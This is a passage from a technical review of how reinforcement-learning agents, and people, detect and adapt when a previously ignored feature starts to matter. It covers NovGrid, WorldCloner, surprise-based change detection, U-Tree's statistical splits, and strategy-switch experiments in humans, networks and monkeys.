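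A small modification would turn the task into a test of a relevance change. During training, both keys would open the door, and their positions would vary. The states of holding the yellow key and holding the blue key would then be bisimilar, and a perfect filter would merge them. After the change, only the blue key would work. Both colours should appear throughout training, because an agent that first saw a blue key after the change might fail only because the key was unfamiliar.

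Another of NovGrid's changes, ColorRestriction, comes closer to this. The agent can interact only with yellow objects during training and only with blue ones afterwards. Balloch and colleagues write that it "will have to learn to pay attention to the color of objects". It could ignore colour before the change if every useful object in the training world was yellow and nothing blue got in the way. They report no results for this change.

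### WorldCloner: a world model made of rules

In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) used NovGrid to test WorldCloner, an agent whose world model is a list of rules. Each rule has a condition on the current state, an action and an effect. One rule might be that if the agent faces the locked door while holding the yellow key and uses the unlock action, the door unlocks.

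A condition gives a range or a set of allowed values for each feature, such as a column between 2 and 5 or a key colour of yellow. After every step, WorldCloner compares what happened with its rules:

- If no rule fits, it creates one that matches only the state it has just seen.
- If a rule has the right action and effect but its condition is too narrow, it widens the condition to include the new state.
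- If a rule applies but predicts the wrong effect, it splits the rule's condition and records the exception.

Once the agent has learned the task, WorldCloner stops updating the rules and the policy. It resumes updating them when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when predictions fail repeatedly in the same state. After the keys swap, the yellow key has no effect on the door, so WorldCloner deletes the old rule. The policy, a neural network trained with PPO, then learns from a mixture of 60% real and 40% simulated experience. In the simulation the yellow key no longer opens the door, so the value of carrying it there falls and the agent explores more. When the agent eventually tries the blue key, WorldCloner needs only one success to create the new rule.

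WorldCloner can also learn to ignore colour while keeping it as a feature in the rule. If both keys worked during training, the rule's condition would widen to "yellow or blue". If the yellow key later failed, WorldCloner would create an exception that records the key's colour. It could still take several failures to learn that colour explains them, because WorldCloner splits a condition along the feature with the widest range, which may be a position instead.

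The rules keep colour because the researchers supply it as an input. The rule learner receives a list of features from MiniGrid: the type, colour and position of each object, the agent's position, orientation and inventory, and the state of each door. It doesn't have to extract colour from an image, which is the step where a learned filter could drop it.

WorldCloner's rules also predict only changes of state, so under rule B none of them would fail and learning would never restart.

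### WorldCloner against PPO and DreamerV2

Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with PPO and DreamerV2 in two 8-by-8 worlds: DoorKey, the task with the two keys, and LavaShortcutMaze, a maze with a pool of lava on the side nearest the goal. In the LavaProof change, lava that used to destroy the agent becomes harmless. LavaHurts is the reverse.

The main measure, adaptive efficiency, is the number of real steps the agent needs after the change to reach 95% of its final performance. The researchers also counted updates to the policy. The figures are averages over three runs.

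| Change | Measure | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys swap | Real steps | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Keys swap | Policy updates | 2,250,000 | 382,000,000 | 1,630,000 |
| Lava becomes safe | Real steps | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes safe | Policy updates | 139,000 | Did not adapt | 138,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly | Real steps | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
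| Lava becomes deadly | Policy updates | 2,080,000 | 756,000,000 | 1,780,000 |

To adapt to the key swap, DreamerV2 needed just over half as many real steps as WorldCloner but 234 times as many policy updates, because it trains its policy entirely in imagination. All three agents eventually earned a reward of about 0.97, the same as before the swap. Results varied widely between runs when the keys swapped and when the lava became deadly. In some runs, DreamerV2 and WorldCloner found the new solution early but did not settle on it.

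DreamerV2 recovers after the swap, so a learned world model can adapt to it. We can't conclude the same about a filtered model, because DreamerV2 reconstructs the whole image and the difference between the keys already mattered before the swap.

LavaProof resembles rule C. The old route still leads to the goal, so the agent's rewards stay the same, and only an agent that tries the lava can discover the shorter route. DreamerV2 never found it in several runs of 2.5 million steps each. Its model kept predicting that lava was deadly, its policy learned from those predictions, and the agent never collected the experience that would have corrected them. PPO and WorldCloner found the shortcut because their behaviour varied slightly, though both took more than 25,000 steps to react. Lava had always been relevant, so DreamerV2 failed because it explored too little, not because of a filter.

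### What Balloch's dissertation adds

Balloch (2024) covers both projects in the dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* and argues that fast adaptation depends on what the agent explores and how much valid knowledge it can keep while correcting the rest.

The evidence on exploration comes from 11 methods tested on five changes. Methods that made behaviour more random or explicitly sought varied experience generally adapted best. When the change opened a shortcut, seeking varied experience became more useful and randomness less so. When the change made the task harder, the methods differed little. The method that learned the original task best didn't necessarily adapt best. An agent facing rule C might therefore benefit from exploration that would look wasteful under rule A.

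Balloch modified DreamerV3 to preserve knowledge by making part of its internal state predict named facts, such as whether a mug is in the microwave. On recordings of robot manipulation, these predictions were right 91.9% of the time on average. The model adapted more efficiently than versions without named facts when the robot had to grasp a different object or when an object blocked or unblocked its path. It had no clear advantage when the robot or the target object started in a new position.

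Balloch acknowledges that researchers who know the task choose the facts, and asks what to do without that knowledge. The named properties in Tamassia and colleagues' model have the same limitation.

### Detecting a change by surprise

WorldCloner detects a change when one of its rules fails. Neural world models have no explicit rules, but *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses the predictions of one such model, DreamerV2, to detect changes.

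Surprise is measured with the KL term that TIA and Denoised MDPs use as a storage penalty. This term compares the model's estimates of the latent state with and without the new image. Surprise falls during training as the model learns to predict the next image. When the world changes, the images no longer match the predictions, so surprise should rise.

Detectors usually need a threshold, and choosing one requires some idea of what the change will look like. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid this by calculating a limit from the model itself:

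KL( p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ) ≤ KL( p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | ∅) ) − KL( p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | ∅, x) )

Here *z* is the latent state, *h* the memory, *x* the new image and ∅ a blank memory. The left side is the surprise. The right side measures how much closer the model gets to its full estimate when it sees the image than when it has neither image nor memory. The detector reports a change whenever the surprise exceeds the right side.

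Suppose the full estimate is 10 nats from the blank guess and 3 from the estimate based on the image alone. The limit is then 10 − 3 = 7, so a surprise of 1 is normal. If a strange image raises the surprise to 8 and the distance from the image-only estimate to 6, the limit falls to 10 − 6 = 4 and the detector reports a change. Zollicoffer and colleagues caution that the inequality is an approximation, so the surprise can exceed the limit even when nothing has changed.

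The researchers trained agents in ordinary environments, froze the agents and moved them to altered environments. The false-alarm rate in the unaltered environments was at most 1%. RIQN, an earlier detector that they tuned for each environment, had rates of 52% on DoorKey and 17% to 43% on four Atari games.

They measured detection by the probability that a step after a change gets a higher score than a normal step, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On DoorKey this was 0.94 when the door stopped opening even with the right key, 0.99 when the agent's movements were reversed and 0.73 when lava appeared around the goal. The weakest results came from a simulated four-legged robot with stiffer joints, where the probability was about 0.51 and average delays were 90 to 113 steps.

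A detector can also report a change when the agent has only seen an unfamiliar view. In one DoorKey experiment, the researchers disabled the goal and checked whether the detector reported a change when the agent reached it. Its accuracy was only 0.49, because it also reacted to views the agent had rarely seen in training, such as the back of the door. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised the accuracy to 0.91. This matters after a relevance change because an agent that starts exploring will see unfamiliar views that have nothing to do with the new rule.

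### Surprise and the two kinds of change

Zollicoffer and colleagues did not test a key swap, but their test with a broken door suggests that their method would detect one. An agent that uses the yellow key expects to see an open door but sees a closed one.

In the modified task, both keys work at first. Suppose the model has merged the keys and predicts with 99.9% probability that the door will open. The first failure with the yellow key then produces a surprise of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the agent picks each key equally often and the model retrains without colour, the model learns that the door opens half the time. The surprise falls to 0.69 nats per attempt, the same as for a lock that jams at random half the time. The detector would register that the door had changed, but the remaining surprise wouldn't show that the key's colour explained the change.

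Rule B doesn't produce even the initial warning, because it leaves the images unchanged. Both before and after the change, each new lamp produces a surprise of 0.69 nats in a model that keeps the colour and 0 in a model that has dropped it. The formula for surprise doesn't include the reward, so keeping every detail of the image wouldn't help. Surprise could rise indirectly if the change in reward led the agent to visit unfamiliar places, but an agent that keeps going right sees only familiar images.

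The lamp also leaves the detector no margin for error. If the model keeps the colour, the image alone reveals it, so the limit is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69 nats, the same as the surprise. Predictable features create a margin because they raise the limit without adding to the surprise. In a scene dominated by random features, small model errors could therefore cause false alarms.

Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid using reward. They argue that a fall in reward may come too late to prevent harm and may not point to the right cause, and that many tasks rarely give rewards. Those are good reasons to monitor images for a broken door or a faulty joint. To notice rule B, though, an agent would also need to monitor its reward predictions.

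The policy's behaviour is a poor substitute. In the same experiments, the randomness of the policy's choices was only weakly related to surprise, so an agent can act as decisively as usual when its world model is badly wrong.

### When surprise is a reason to ignore something

Surprise can also indicate that an observation is unreliable. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (December 2025) used it in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* to make agents ignore faulty sensors.

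Their method for several sensors builds on DreamerV3. During training it hides sensors at random, so that a missing sensor doesn't cause surprise. During use, if some readings cause unusually high surprise, the agent looks for a combination of sensors that causes less and acts on those alone. The researchers tested it in simulated driving with up to five sensors failing at once and at least one always intact. The failures included random noise, glare, unstable brightness and delayed images. The method generally kept its performance better than the alternatives, though delayed images hurt every method. Under random noise, it did about as well as an agent trained on that kind of noise.

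An agent with a single sensor has no other sensor to switch to, so it rejects an image if the model's reconstruction error is five standard deviations above the normal average. It then relies on the model's predictions until an acceptable image arrives. The researchers also applied this idea to Cosmos, a large video-prediction model, with noise in three quarters of the input frames. It raised the average quality score of the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810.

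The version with several sensors can treat a rule change as a sensor fault. Suppose a robot has one camera facing the door and another facing the floor. The yellow key stops working, and the door camera shows a closed door where the model predicted an open one. Dropping that camera would lower the surprise, so the mechanism that protects the robot from glare might discard the evidence it needs to detect the rule change, and the robot might carry on as if the door were open.

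The single-sensor version would probably avoid this mistake. It reconstructs each image without using memory, so it checks whether the image is readable rather than whether it matches the model's prediction. The agent has seen closed doors before, so it would accept the image. The check would help less if the rule change came with a new object, because the model might reconstruct that object as badly as a corrupted image.

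Repetition is another clue, and WorldCloner uses it by waiting for a second failure. But a cracked lens also causes repeated errors. It spoils images everywhere, while a changed lock causes errors only at the door, so an agent could tell the two apart by moving away and checking whether the errors continue. It could also compare the camera's readings with a touch sensor's.

Neither method would respond to the lamp under rule B. The same choice between learning and ignoring arises there, but it concerns reward prediction errors instead of images.

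### Agents that can inspect the evidence again

Noticing a change doesn't guarantee a good response. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Their system took a successful solution and changed something that solution relied on, but left the instructions and the goal the same. Averaged over seven models, success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on another and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third. Telling the agents what had changed recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on the first set.

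One task comes close to a relevance change. The agent had to count errors and warnings in log files, and the researchers changed the files' text encoding, which earlier solutions could ignore, so that ordinary searches found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini doubted the zero counts, inspected the raw bytes and decoded the files correctly. In another, the larger GPT-5.5 also found the zeros suspicious, but it repeated the search and reported them. Both agents could return to the original data at any time, which a policy that reads only a filtered latent state cannot do.

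The models differed mostly in what they did after noticing the change. On the first set of tasks, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% and Grok-4.20 in 47.1%. This comparison may favour GPT-5.5 because it also designed the changes, had to solve each altered task before the researchers accepted it, and labelled the attempts.

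Training on altered tasks helped Qwen3-8B, a small model, solve more of them. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it solved 56.9% of the original tasks in the first set and 11.1% of the altered ones. When altered tasks made up half of the training, with the total amount unchanged, it solved 59.8% of the original tasks and 29.5% of the altered ones. Training it also to state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, raised its success on altered tasks to 37.9%.

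## U-Tree: testing ignored distinctions against reward

To notice rule B, some part of the agent has to compare rewards with a feature that the policy ignores. U-Tree, a reinforcement learning algorithm from the 1990s, does this routinely. It records everything the agent observes, starts by treating all situations as the same, and separates two situations only when a statistical test shows that they lead to different rewards. Under good conditions, about 20 trials would be enough to discover that the lamp predicts reward. But U-Tree works from a short list of features that a person has named, not from images.

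### Utile distinctions

*Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993) proposes that an agent should split an internal state in two only when doing so helps it predict utility, the discounted reward it can expect from then on. McCallum calls such a split a utile distinction. The number of internal states then depends on how hard the task is rather than on how much the agent can perceive. Telling red from green is not a utile distinction under rule A, but it becomes one under rules B and C.

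An agent that separates only situations that call for different actions can still choose badly, as McCallum's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State* (1995), shows with a small maze. In a simpler example, one corridor gives a reward of 1 and leads to a room where pressing a button gives 1. Another corridor gives no reward and leads to a room where pressing the button gives 3. Pressing is best in both rooms, so the agent doesn't need to tell them apart to act well once inside. But if it merges the rooms, it values both at their average, 2. It then values the first corridor at 3 and the second at 2, when the true totals are 2 and 3. McCallum's test therefore separates situations that differ in either their best action or their utility.

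### How U-Tree grows its tree

McCallum (1996), in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, describes the full algorithm:

1. After every step, the agent stores the action, observation and reward, linked to the record of the step before.
2. It sorts the record down a tree. Each branching point checks one feature, either now or a fixed number of steps ago. The leaves are the agent's internal states and hold its value estimates. At first there is only one leaf.
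3. From time to time, the agent adds trial branches below each leaf, called the fringe, and sorts the leaf's stored records into them.
4. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the future rewards in these branches. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of values at or below each level. If the gap is too large to be chance, the branches become permanent.

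The agent can use a new split immediately because it can sort its raw records of past experience into the new leaves. The earlier G-algorithm also split states by testing rewards, but it kept no raw records. As McCallum points out, it had to reset its value estimates to zero after every split and relearn that part of the task.

### Driving in traffic

McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated four-lane highway with faster and slower trucks. The agent could look ahead in three lanes, look back, or move into the lane it was looking at, but couldn't change speed. It lost 10 points for scraping a slower truck and 1 point while a faster truck behind it was honking, and otherwise earned 0.1 per step.

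Eight features described what the agent could hear and see, including the distance, direction and colour of whatever it was looking at. They allowed over 2,500 combinations. Some situations required a memory of three steps, so a table covering every three-step history would have needed more than 15 billion entries. U-Tree learned the task with 143 internal states and did better than a policy that an expert had written by hand. (According to McCallum's dissertation, that comparison used an easier version with only slower vehicles.)

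In the easier version, the learned tree never used colour, but every stored record still included it. If hitting a red vehicle later carried a much larger penalty than hitting a blue one, U-Tree could test for that difference without first recovering colour from an image. McCallum kept the rules fixed, so the experiment shows that U-Tree can leave out an irrelevant feature but doesn't test whether it can bring one back when it becomes relevant.

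### How many trials rule B requires

Suppose the agent always goes right and tests only trials from after the change. It has seen *n* green trials, which all paid 1, and *n* red trials, which all paid 0. If colour made no difference, every way of distributing the *n* rewards of 1 among the 2*n* trials would be equally likely. There are C(2n, n) ways, and two of them separate the colours perfectly, one in each direction. The two-sided exact probability of such a result is therefore

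p = 2 / C(2n, n)

With three trials of each colour, p is 2/20 = 0.1. With four, it is 2/70, or about 0.029, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Because the lamp's colour is random, it takes about 10 trials on average to see four of each.

An agent doesn't know in advance that the lamp is the feature to test. If it tests 1,000 irrelevant features at a threshold of 0.05, about 50 could pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00005. Eight trials of each colour are then too few (p = 0.00016), but nine are enough (p = 0.00004). Seeing nine of each takes about 21 trials on average.

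The table extends the calculation to other kinds of search. In the last column, one trial of each colour has the wrong reward.

| What the agent tests | Trials of each kind, perfect separation | Trials of each kind, one exception in each |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 4 | 7 |
| 1,000 features | 9 | 13 |
| 1,000 features, each tested 1,000 times | 14 | 19 |
| All 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features | 14 | 18 |
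| All 166 million triples of 1,000 features | 18 | 23 |

The third row matters for an agent that rechecks as new trials arrive, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

McCallum's implementation compares each branch with the whole leaf instead of with the other branches, which saves time but makes the test less sensitive than this. Half the rewards in the leaf are 1, so the gap between the green branch and the leaf is 0.5 instead of 1. The test then needs about 12 trials of each colour by the standard large-sample formula, even for a single feature.

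### Noise, delay and combinations

Suppose the agent sees only the total of the door's reward and four unrelated payoffs, each 0 or 1 at random. The unrelated payoffs add a variance of 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the total, while the lamp's colour shifts the average total by 1. A standard test of averages needs about 16 trials of each lamp colour for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, or about 48 if the agent tests 1,000 features. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples both trial counts.

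U-Tree avoids some of this noise by adding the tree's estimate of what follows to the next reward, instead of summing all the later rewards. But this can hide a delayed effect. Suppose the right door leads into a corridor, and the reward comes at the far end. If the tree has a single leaf for the corridor, that leaf has the same value after a green lamp as after a red one, so the test at the door shows no difference. U-Tree must first detect, inside the corridor, that the lamp's colour one step earlier predicts the reward. If the delay is longer than the history it searches, it never detects the connection.

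The driving agent showed a similar weakness. It learned to look backwards when a crash had become unavoidable, which McCallum compares to a scared person covering their eyes. It probably did this because the tree put the backward view before a crash in the same leaf as harmless backward glances, so the estimated value of that view was too high.

Some features matter only in combination, like a lamp and a sign whose colours have to match. U-Tree can find the combination if its fringe is at least two layers deep. As the table shows, this requires only a few more trials, but the number of tests grows much faster. With eight features and the previous action, each checked at any of three time steps, there are 27 possible branching points. A three-layer fringe has 27³, or 19,683, possible sequences below every leaf. McCallum reduces this number by skipping leaves that have few records or little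 variation in reward, and by testing each combination in only one order.

### Noticing the lamp before using it

These figures assume that the agent tests only recent trials, but U-Tree normally keeps its old ones. Suppose a leaf holds 1,000 trials of each colour from rule A, all with a reward of 1. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test comparing the two colours directly reaches the 0.05 level only after about 63 new trials of each colour. An exact test on the same records would need about six new red trials, because the probability that six zeros all fall under the same colour by chance is about 0.03.

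Even after the split, the old rewards would keep the agent going right under red until the red leaf held 1,500 new trials. McCallum suggests limiting the number of stored records and discarding the oldest. This helps the agent adapt to a changing environment but leaves less evidence about rare events.

### Rule C and the need to explore

U-Tree's test can't detect rule C while the agent always goes right. If the agent goes left at random on 5% of trials, it needs about 200 trials on average to try the left door four times under each colour, or about 430 to try it nine times. Under rule A, this exploration reduces the average reward by 0.03 per trial. McCallum's agent explored less as training went on, so a change late in training would have been harder to detect.

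McCallum also proposed guiding exploration by counting how often the agent has tried each action in each branch of the fringe. The agent then explores distinctions it has not yet adopted, which made learning about twice as fast in McCallum's tests. An agent with the lamp in its fringe could count recent visits to the left door under each lamp colour, even while its policy ignored the lamp. A bonus based on a filtered latent state, like TEB's, can't separate those visits by colour if the filter has removed the lamp.

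### Carrying an abstraction to a new task

U-Tree starts with no distinctions and adds them as needed. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, start with every variable, learn a task, and then look for variables that the agent could have ignored. They call a variable "policy irrelevant" in a given situation if some optimal policy chooses the same action whatever the variable's value. Under rule A, the lamp is policy irrelevant because going right is always best.

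They offer two ways to test for this. The first trains the agent many times and checks statistically whether the same action stays best as the variable changes. The second builds a probabilistic model of the environment, samples many possible versions of the environment from it, and solves each one. It needs less data than the first but more computation.

Jong and Stone tested the first method on a simulated taxi that had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination on a 5-by-5 grid. After 25 training runs of about 75,000 steps each, the method correctly found that the destination mattered only once the passenger was in the taxi. However, it wrongly treated the taxi's north-south position as irrelevant when the passenger was on board and the taxi was in the rightmost column. It did so because the best move there is usually left, but the position matters if the passenger wants to go to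 the landmark in the upper right corner.

The researchers then used these rules on 10-by-10 maps with new obstacles, assuming that whatever had been irrelevant would stay irrelevant. To limit the damage if this was wrong, they confined each rule to an option, a course of action that the agent can choose to follow for a while. The agent ignores the variable only while following the option, and still sees every variable when deciding whether to follow it. With these options, it learned the larger maps much faster than an ordinary agent.

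The same design would protect an agent from rule B. An option learned under rule A would ignore the lamp and go right. But the agent would still see the lamp when choosing between this option and the two doors, so it could learn to go left under red. The old abstraction might slow it down at first, but wouldn't limit what it could eventually learn. In a task-filtered world model, by contrast, every decision depends on the filtered state.

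Testing one variable at a time can also be misleading. Jong and Stone note that if a relevant variable has an exact duplicate, either copy is irrelevant as long as the other remains, but the two together are relevant. For example, a lamp and its reflection in a window would each test as irrelevant, but an agent that ignored both would no longer know the lamp's colour. Jong and Stone's method therefore tests sets of variables before ignoring them together.

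### From named features to images

Many image-based agents already meet one of U-Tree's requirements, because their replay buffers store the original images. But these agents lack a list of candidate features to compare with reward. With a fixed camera, the pixels could serve as this list. A 64-by-64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and with a Bonferroni correction for that many tests, 11 trials of each lamp colour are enough. If the camera moves, the lamp appears in different pixels from one image to the next, so no single pixel reliably shows its colour.

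*Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018) uses the tree to approximate a neural network's value estimates. The researchers tried the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test but chose a faster one that looks for splits that reduce variance. Under rule B, splitting by lamp colour would reduce the variance of the right door's reward from 0.25 to 0. But this tree is meant to make a trained network easier to understand, not to find features that the network has dropped. If the network ignores the lamp, splitting on lamp colour would not help a tree that only imitates the network.

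Later work has also looked for abstractions that don't depend on a particular task. In slides from 2023, Stone lists policy irrelevance alongside a 2022 method based on causal dynamics, or which variables influence which others. Changing only the reward would not alter such an abstraction. But the lamp influences nothing except the reward, so a method based only on dynamics might discard it.

An encoder's output could also supply the candidates. CausalDreamer's tokenizer, for example, produces 4,096 numbers per frame, so ten trials of each colour would be enough if one of those numbers recorded the lamp's colour. But a network usually spreads a feature over many numbers, and testing every combination is impossible. A reward predictor that reads set-aside features can learn the right combination instead. Checking it on held-out trials is a single test, so it needs no correction for thousands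 of candidates, and four correctly predicted rewards of each kind would be enough. The predictor would need more trials than that to learn the combination, and could learn it only if the encoder had kept the lamp's colour.

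## People and small networks: when an ignored colour becomes a cue

U-Tree finds a newly useful feature by testing a list of named candidates against reward. People sometimes find one without a list or any hint that one exists. In a series of experiments, participants learned to respond to the position or movement of a pattern while its colour varied at random. Then, without anyone telling them, the colour began to predict the correct answer. Some participants suddenly started using it, while others never did. A network with only two inputs reproduces much of this behaviour, and its equations show how a suppressed input can regain influence.

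### A colour that nobody mentions

In *Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Internally Driven Strategy Shifts*, Schuck, Gaschler and colleagues (2015) showed 36 people a patch of small squares, all red or all green, inside a white frame. Participants pressed a left or right button depending on which corner of the frame the patch was nearest, with two opposite corners for each button. For the first 336 trials the colour was random. After that, each colour always went with one button. Judging by the corner still worked, and participants got no feedback on individual trials, so they had little reason to look for another method.

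On about a fifth of the trials, the researchers put the patch exactly in the middle of the frame. Someone who judges only by position has to guess on these trials, while someone who uses colour can press the button that goes with the patch's colour.

Eleven of the 36 participants (31%) switched to colour. Another 16% noticed the pattern but didn't use it, and 53% never noticed it in more than 700 trials. The switches were abrupt and spread evenly over the experiment.

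A group average can make such jumps look gradual. Gaschler, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Incidental covariation learning leading to strategy change*, used four colours, one for each corner. On centred patches, the average share of answers that matched the colour rose smoothly from 25% (chance) to over 50%. Individually, some people jumped to heavy use of colour, at different times, and others never changed. People used colour just as much when the centred patches were introduced only halfway through, so these test trials probably didn't cause the switches.

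In one group, 76% of participants could name all four pairings afterwards, and those were the people who used colour. This is far more than the 31% in the first experiment, so the share who switch depends heavily on the task and the amount of practice.

*Spontaneous discovery of novel task solutions in children* (Schuck, Li and colleagues, 2022) found no sign that people who are worse at ignoring distractions discover the colour more often. Thirteen of 47 children and 11 of 39 adults switched to colour, although the children made more errors and had poorer working memory. The samples were too small to rule out a modest difference.

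### Colour in the brain before the switch

The 36 participants in the 2015 study did the task in a brain scanner. Schuck and colleagues trained a classifier to tell red trials from green ones using activity in small regions of the brain. Activity in visual cortex distinguished the colours throughout. In the people who later switched, activity in medial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, also began to distinguish them in the five minutes or so before the switch. This change came before they reported becoming aware of the pattern, which happened at about the time they switched.

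One block of trials before the switch, this signal correctly classified 73% of participants as future switchers or non-switchers, a modest improvement on the 69% achieved by predicting that nobody would switch. The difference in brain activity between the two groups is better evidence, though it rests on 11 switchers. *Representational changes of latent strategies in rat medial prefrontal cortex precede changes in behaviour* (Powell and Redish, 2016) reports a similar order of events in rats. When the rule for earning reward changed, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex shifted after the animals had learned of the change but before they acted differently.

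People who don't use a feature may still learn about it. In the last blocks of their experiment, Gaschler and colleagues paired some colours with the wrong corners. Participants followed the colour on 24% of these trials. When they correctly followed the corner, they took about 29 milliseconds longer than usual. The researchers conclude that everyone had learned the pairings and only some people decided to use them. The evidence that everyone learned them is indirect, because people who relied more on colour for the centred patches also tended to slow down more, and no one who ignored colour could name all the pairings.

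*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reports that people kept learning about locations that had no bearing on reward, even after 600 trials over three days. An ignored feature can therefore remain available for people to learn about, unlike a lamp's colours once DBC's encoder has merged them.

### A network with two gates

In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) gave 99 people a similar task with clouds of orange or purple dots. The direction of movement determined the correct button, and participants found out after every response whether it was correct. On the hardest trials only 5% of the dots moved together, and people did little better than chance. After 400 trials, colour began to predict the correct button as well.

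The researchers also trained 99 small networks on the task. Each network has one input for motion, x_m, and one for colour, x_c:

output = g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + noise

Each input is multiplied by a weight, *w*, and a gate, *g*. A positive output means one button and a negative output the other. Training reduces the loss

loss = ½ (output − y)² + λ (|g_m| + |g_c|)

Here *y* is the correct answer, +1 or −1, and λ is 0.07. The second term, L1 regularisation, penalises open gates. While colour is useless, this term keeps the colour gate close to zero, so the network is a very small task filter. The researchers also added random noise to every update of the weights and gates.

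To identify sudden switches, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each participant's accuracy on the hardest trials. They counted a switch if accuracy rose more steeply than for anyone in a control group for whom colour never became useful. They applied the same method to the networks.

| Measure | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden switches | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Average delay after colour became useful | 130 trials | 175 trials |
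| Accuracy on the hardest trials, just before → just after the switch | 62% → 83% | 66% → 86% |

*What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) lists sudden jumps in performance among the features of animal learning that are hard to reconcile with how neural networks train. Löwe and colleagues' networks produce such jumps through gradual training. Another feature on the list is that animals often need only a couple of trials to learn a new rule, and the networks don't learn that quickly.

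### Why a closed gate stays closed, and how noise reopens it

Let *e* be the amount by which the output falls short of the correct answer. Once colour is useful, the colour input always has the same sign as the correct answer and a size of about 0.22. The learning rate is 0.6, so each trial changes the colour weight and a slightly open colour gate as follows:

change in w_c = 0.6 × 0.22 × g_c × e + noise

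change in g_c = 0.6 × 0.22 × w_c × e − 0.6 × 0.07 + noise

As in the linear version of the lamp example, the weight learns in proportion to the gate. If the error is 0.8, a gate of 0.5 lets the weight grow by 0.053 per trial, a gate of 0.05 by 0.005, and a closed gate not at all. The gate also has to overcome the penalty. Leaving out the noise, it opens further only if

w_c × e > 0.07 / 0.22 ≈ 0.32

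With an error of 0.8, the gate opens only if the weight exceeds 0.4, because below that the penalty closes the gate faster than the error opens it. The networks start with weights and gates of 0.01, so without noise the colour input should stay suppressed. When Löwe and colleagues removed the noise, no network switched.

Noise helps mainly by changing the colour weight while the colour gate is closed. The weight has no penalty of its own and barely affects the output when the gate is near zero, so training doesn't correct it and it drifts at random. With noise of 0.05 per trial, its average size should be about 1.1 after the 800 trials before the change. Löwe and colleagues measured an average of 1.2 in the networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others. The colour gates were close to zero in both groups.

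With an error of 0.8, a weight of 1.2 pushes the gate open by 0.127 per trial, three times the 0.042 by which the penalty closes it. A weight of 0.4 only just cancels the penalty. Once the gate starts to open, the weight grows too, which opens the gate faster, so accuracy rises abruptly. If a network's weight is too small, the gate stays closed until noise pushes the network past the threshold, which helps to explain why the delays vary.

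The early weights, which Löwe and colleagues call "silent knowledge", make the gate respond more strongly once colour starts to predict the answer. They can't encode which colour goes with which answer, because colour was random before the change. When the researchers gave new networks weights as large as those of the switchers, the share that switched rose from 46.5% to 70.7%.

The L1 penalty pushes a gate towards zero with the same force however small the gate is, which creates the threshold. An L2 penalty, based on the square of the gate, weakens as the gate closes. Networks with an L2 penalty, or none, generally started using colour sooner and didn't divide into those that switched and those that didn't. With the L1 penalty, a larger λ made switches rarer and later.

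### How close the match with people is

To match the networks to people, the researchers chose a learning rate that fit people's average learning speed and adjusted the motion inputs so that each network was as accurate as one of the participants before the change. The share of networks that switched also depends strongly on the noise, rising from none without noise to all above a level of about 0.05, the value in the main experiment. A larger network with 48 hidden units switched in only 18 of 99 runs. The near-identical totals of 49 and 46 are therefore weak evidence that people and networks share a mechanism. The finding that a single learning rule produces sudden switches in only some networks, after varying delays, is more informative.

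The networks also receive the correct answer on every trial. The participants in the 2015 study switched without such feedback, and so did many people in a control experiment by Löwe and colleagues that replaced feedback with instructions. People may have learned how colour related to their own responses, which the networks' equations don't include.

Whether the brain has anything like the gate penalty is uncertain. In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments in a perceptual insight task*, Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) found that people who reached N2, a deeper stage of sleep, during a 20-minute nap were more likely to discover the colour rule afterwards. They suggest that sleep may weaken connections in a way that resembles regularisation, but their evidence for this link is exploratory.

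### Learned irrelevance

The old method keeps working in the colour-cue experiments, but in set-shifting experiments it fails, and the animal has to use a previously useless feature. Baxter and Gaffan (2006), in *Asymmetry of attentional set in rhesus monkeys learning colour and shape discriminations*, trained eight monkeys to choose between two coloured characters on a screen. In six successive problems, colour determined the reward for five monkeys and shape determined it for the other three. The researchers then introduced new colours and shapes and made the reward depend on the other feature.

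The monkeys that moved from colour to shape made an average of 117 errors before reaching 90% correct, compared with 18 for those that moved from shape to colour. The two features had been about equally hard at the start of training, with 187 errors for colour and 217 for shape. Having been irrelevant earlier therefore slowed learning about shape but not about colour, though the size of the difference is uncertain with so few monkeys. *Fos expression in the brains of rats performing an attentional set-shifting task* also reports that rats needed more trials to learn a discrimination when it depended on a previously irrelevant feature.

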